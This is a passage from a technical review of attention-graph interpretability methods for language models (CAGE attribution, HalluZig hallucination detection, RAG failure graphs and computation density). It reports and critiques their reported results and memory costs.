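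The training gains are a good reason to use FlowTracer in training, but they are weak evidence that information follows the routes FlowTracer finds. A weighting can help a model learn for reasons unrelated to how the model moved information when it generated the answer.

### CAGE

Many existing methods explain a generated answer by scoring the prompt tokens for each answer token and adding up the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this row attribution and argue that it ignores how earlier generated text influences later text. Their alternative, CAGE, includes that influence and traces it back to the prompt.

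CAGE can use any attribution method that scores earlier tokens for one prediction. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token sum to 1. These form a matrix $A$ whose rows are receiving tokens and whose columns are sources. The total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The powers of $A$ correspond to paths of one step, two steps and so on. The series ends because every step goes to an earlier token. Like rollout, the calculation multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products, but each step goes from one token to another instead of from one layer to the next.

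Suppose a model writes two sentences in reply to a two-sentence prompt. The first reply sentence depends 80 percent on prompt sentence 1 and 20 percent on prompt sentence 2. The second reply sentence depends 10 percent on prompt sentence 1, 30 percent on prompt sentence 2 and 60 percent on the first reply sentence. For the second reply sentence, row attribution gives prompt sentences 1 and 2 scores of 0.1 and 0.3. CAGE adds their indirect influence through the first reply sentence, which raises the scores to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so prompt sentence 1 now ranks higher.

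Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on four language models, using five ways to compute the underlying scores. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and measured coverage, the fraction of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an even share of the score. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, when the underlying method deleted sentences and measured the effect, coverage rose from 0.19 with row attribution to 0.44 with CAGE.

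This measure may favour CAGE somewhat. Following indirect paths means averaging several sets of scores, which tends to even them out, and a method does better on this measure when its scores are similar across the original sentences. The measure also assumes that the model needed all of those sentences equally.

The other test removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. A smaller area under the curve is better. CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons, though some margins were tiny. On MorehopQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, CAGE reduced the area for Qwen3-8B from 0.305 to 0.230 with edge scores based on deletion, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 with scores based on attention multiplied by integrated gradients. The quality of the edge scores therefore still matters a great deal.

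These results are good evidence that indirect influence helps identify important prompt sentences. They don't confirm the paths, because the test deletes only prompt sentences. To check that a fact influenced the answer through a particular generated sentence, one would have to change that sentence and see whether the influence disappeared.

CAGE also can't represent a sentence that counts against the output. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative scores, but the totals grew out of control and switched sign along the paths. They write that allowing negative scores or relaxing the rescaling consistently made the results worse. But in their table, dropping the rescaling slightly improved the attention-based scores for Qwen3-8B, from 0.351 to 0.346 (lower is better).

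### Detecting errors from the shape of the graph

Some researchers use the graph to predict whether an answer is wrong, without trying to explain it. In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) detect hallucinations, which are confident statements that are false or unsupported. They average the heads in each layer, keep a fixed percentage of the strongest weights as edges, and track how loops in the graph appear and disappear from layer to layer.

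The tracking method is called zigzag persistence. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, it inserts a graph with the edges of both. Moving from a layer to this combined graph adds edges, and moving on to the next layer removes some. The method records the first and last layer in which each loop appears, and a trained classifier uses the pattern of these lifetimes to judge the response.

The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated response as more suspect than a random accurate one. Random guessing scores 50. The other method in the table is a simpler statistic computed from attention.

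| Dataset and model | Attention statistic | HalluZig |
|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7b | 72.3 | 82.1 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8b | 68.2 | 82.6 |
| RAGTruth summaries, Llama-2-7b | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8b | 54.1 | 73.3 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8b | 55.6 | 73.0 |

On NQ-Open, another attention-based method scored 74.8, slightly above HalluZig. Samaga and colleagues report the best of several runs for HalluZig, which overstates its typical performance. HalluZig is also trained on labelled examples, while the attention statistic in the table requires no training.

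They suggest that stable loops reflect a consolidated concept and short-lived ones may reflect circular reasoning. But under the causal mask, every step of attention leads to an earlier token, so attention can't be followed in a circle. The loops exist only if one ignores the direction of the edges. For example, a loop forms whenever token 3 attends to tokens 1 and 2 and token 2 attends to token 1, and this pattern is little evidence of circular reasoning.

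The number of loops also depends on the text's length. A connected graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ edges has $E - V + 1$ independent loops. If the method keeps a tenth of all token pairs, a 100-token text has 495 edges and 396 loops, while a 200-token text has 1,990 edges and 1,791 loops. If hallucinated responses tend to be longer or shorter than accurate ones, a classifier that uses the number of loops could be relying on response length.

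One result suggests that the signal lies at least partly in the text. On RAGTruth, HalluZig worked about as well with attention from a model that hadn't written the summaries. The AUROC was 72.9 with Llama-2-13b and 74.5 with Mistral-7b, compared with 73.4 for the model that wrote them. This helps with checking text from a closed model, but a different model's attention can't show how the error arose.

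*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* looks for errors in systems that fetch documents and add them to the prompt. Its graphs come from circuit tracing, which holds attention patterns fixed, so their edges are not attention weights. On three question-answering datasets, graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their flow was less concentrated on a single node.

A classifier trained on these graphs judged correctness about 11.5 percentage points more accurately, on average, than the language model did when asked whether its own answer was right. Part of the gap may exist because only the classifier had training examples. The difference in shape also doesn't establish that a well-connected graph causes a correct answer, since an easy question could produce both.

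In the same study, the researchers also changed the attention in Llama 3 8B. In the lower layers, they strengthened attention among question tokens and weakened attention to the retrieved documents. In the higher layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. On 667 questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents, accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent, or about 34 more correct answers.

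The researchers changed the attention and the answers improved, which is better evidence about the model's routes than a detector can give. But their main comparison is only between making all three changes and making none, so it doesn't show which change helped, or whether a similar change elsewhere would have helped as much.

### How much of the graph does a prediction need?

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measure how small a part of the graph can reproduce a model's prediction. They build on Information Flow Routes, but score each edge by the length of the vector it carries, relative to the other edges into the same node. Starting at the readout, they repeatedly add the strongest available edge until the subgraph reaches a chosen size. They then set all other edges to zero and compare the model's next-word probabilities with the original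 ones.

In tests of ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on short Wikipedia passages, about 0.1 percent of the edges was enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1 percent recovered 40 to 60 percent of the probability. Beyond that, each improvement took many more edges. Attention makes up more than 99 percent of all edges but only about half of the 0.1 percent that recovers the most likely token. The rest are residual connections and feed-forward sublayers, which a graph built only from attention would miss.

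Less certain predictions tended to need more edges, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.22 across the models. Rare words also needed more edges than common ones.

Unlike a detector, this method tests the subgraph directly by running the model without the other edges. A successful test shows that the selected edges are sufficient, but other subgraphs of the same size might work equally well. Setting edges to zero can also put the model in an unnatural state. Kervadec and colleagues got similar results when they removed attention edges before softmax, as attention knockout does.

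Scoring edges by vector length also reproduced the output better than scoring them by closeness to the receiving hidden state. In the ALTI comparison, however, closeness was clearly better than length at ranking input tokens. The best edge score may depend on whether the aim is to rank tokens or to find a working subgraph.

### Long inputs

The number of attention weights grows with the square of the text length. Kervadec and colleagues count about 5 million edges for a 100-token input in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. At 8,000 tokens, the same model has about 33 billion attention weights, which take up about 66 gigabytes at two bytes each. Even with passages of about 40 words, Kervadec and colleagues had to discard some inputs because the computer ran out of memory or the calculation became unstable.

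Averaging saves most of this memory. One matrix for all heads and layers needs only about 32 million weights at 8,000 tokens, or 64 megabytes. A program can add each layer's weights to a running total and then delete them. Fast implementations of attention usually don't store the weights, so FlowTracer runs the model once more on the finished text to get them. With Qwen3-4B, this extra run and the flow calculation made a training step 2.2 percent longer at 1,000 tokens and 4.5 percent longer at 8,000. However, the average no longer shows which head or layer moved the content.

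Computation can be a tighter limit than memory. By Abnar and Zuidema's formula, finding separate maximum flows for 8,000 tokens would take about 360 million times as much computation as for 58 tokens. Samaga and colleagues say HalluZig's main limitation is the computation needed to track loops in long texts. FlowTracer, by contrast, needs only one backward and one forward pass over its edges.

Walker and Ewetz reduce the number of pairs to analyze by grouping tokens into sentences and averaging the scores between each pair of sentences. For a 1,000-token text with 40 sentences, this turns 499,500 pairs of tokens into 780 pairs of sentences. But if only one number in a 25-token sentence matters, averaging its score with those of the 24 other tokens can hide it.

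Dong and colleagues expect attention graphs to become noisier at 16,000 tokens and above, a problem that more memory wouldn't solve. They suggest that the method for extracting flow may have to adapt to the length of the text.
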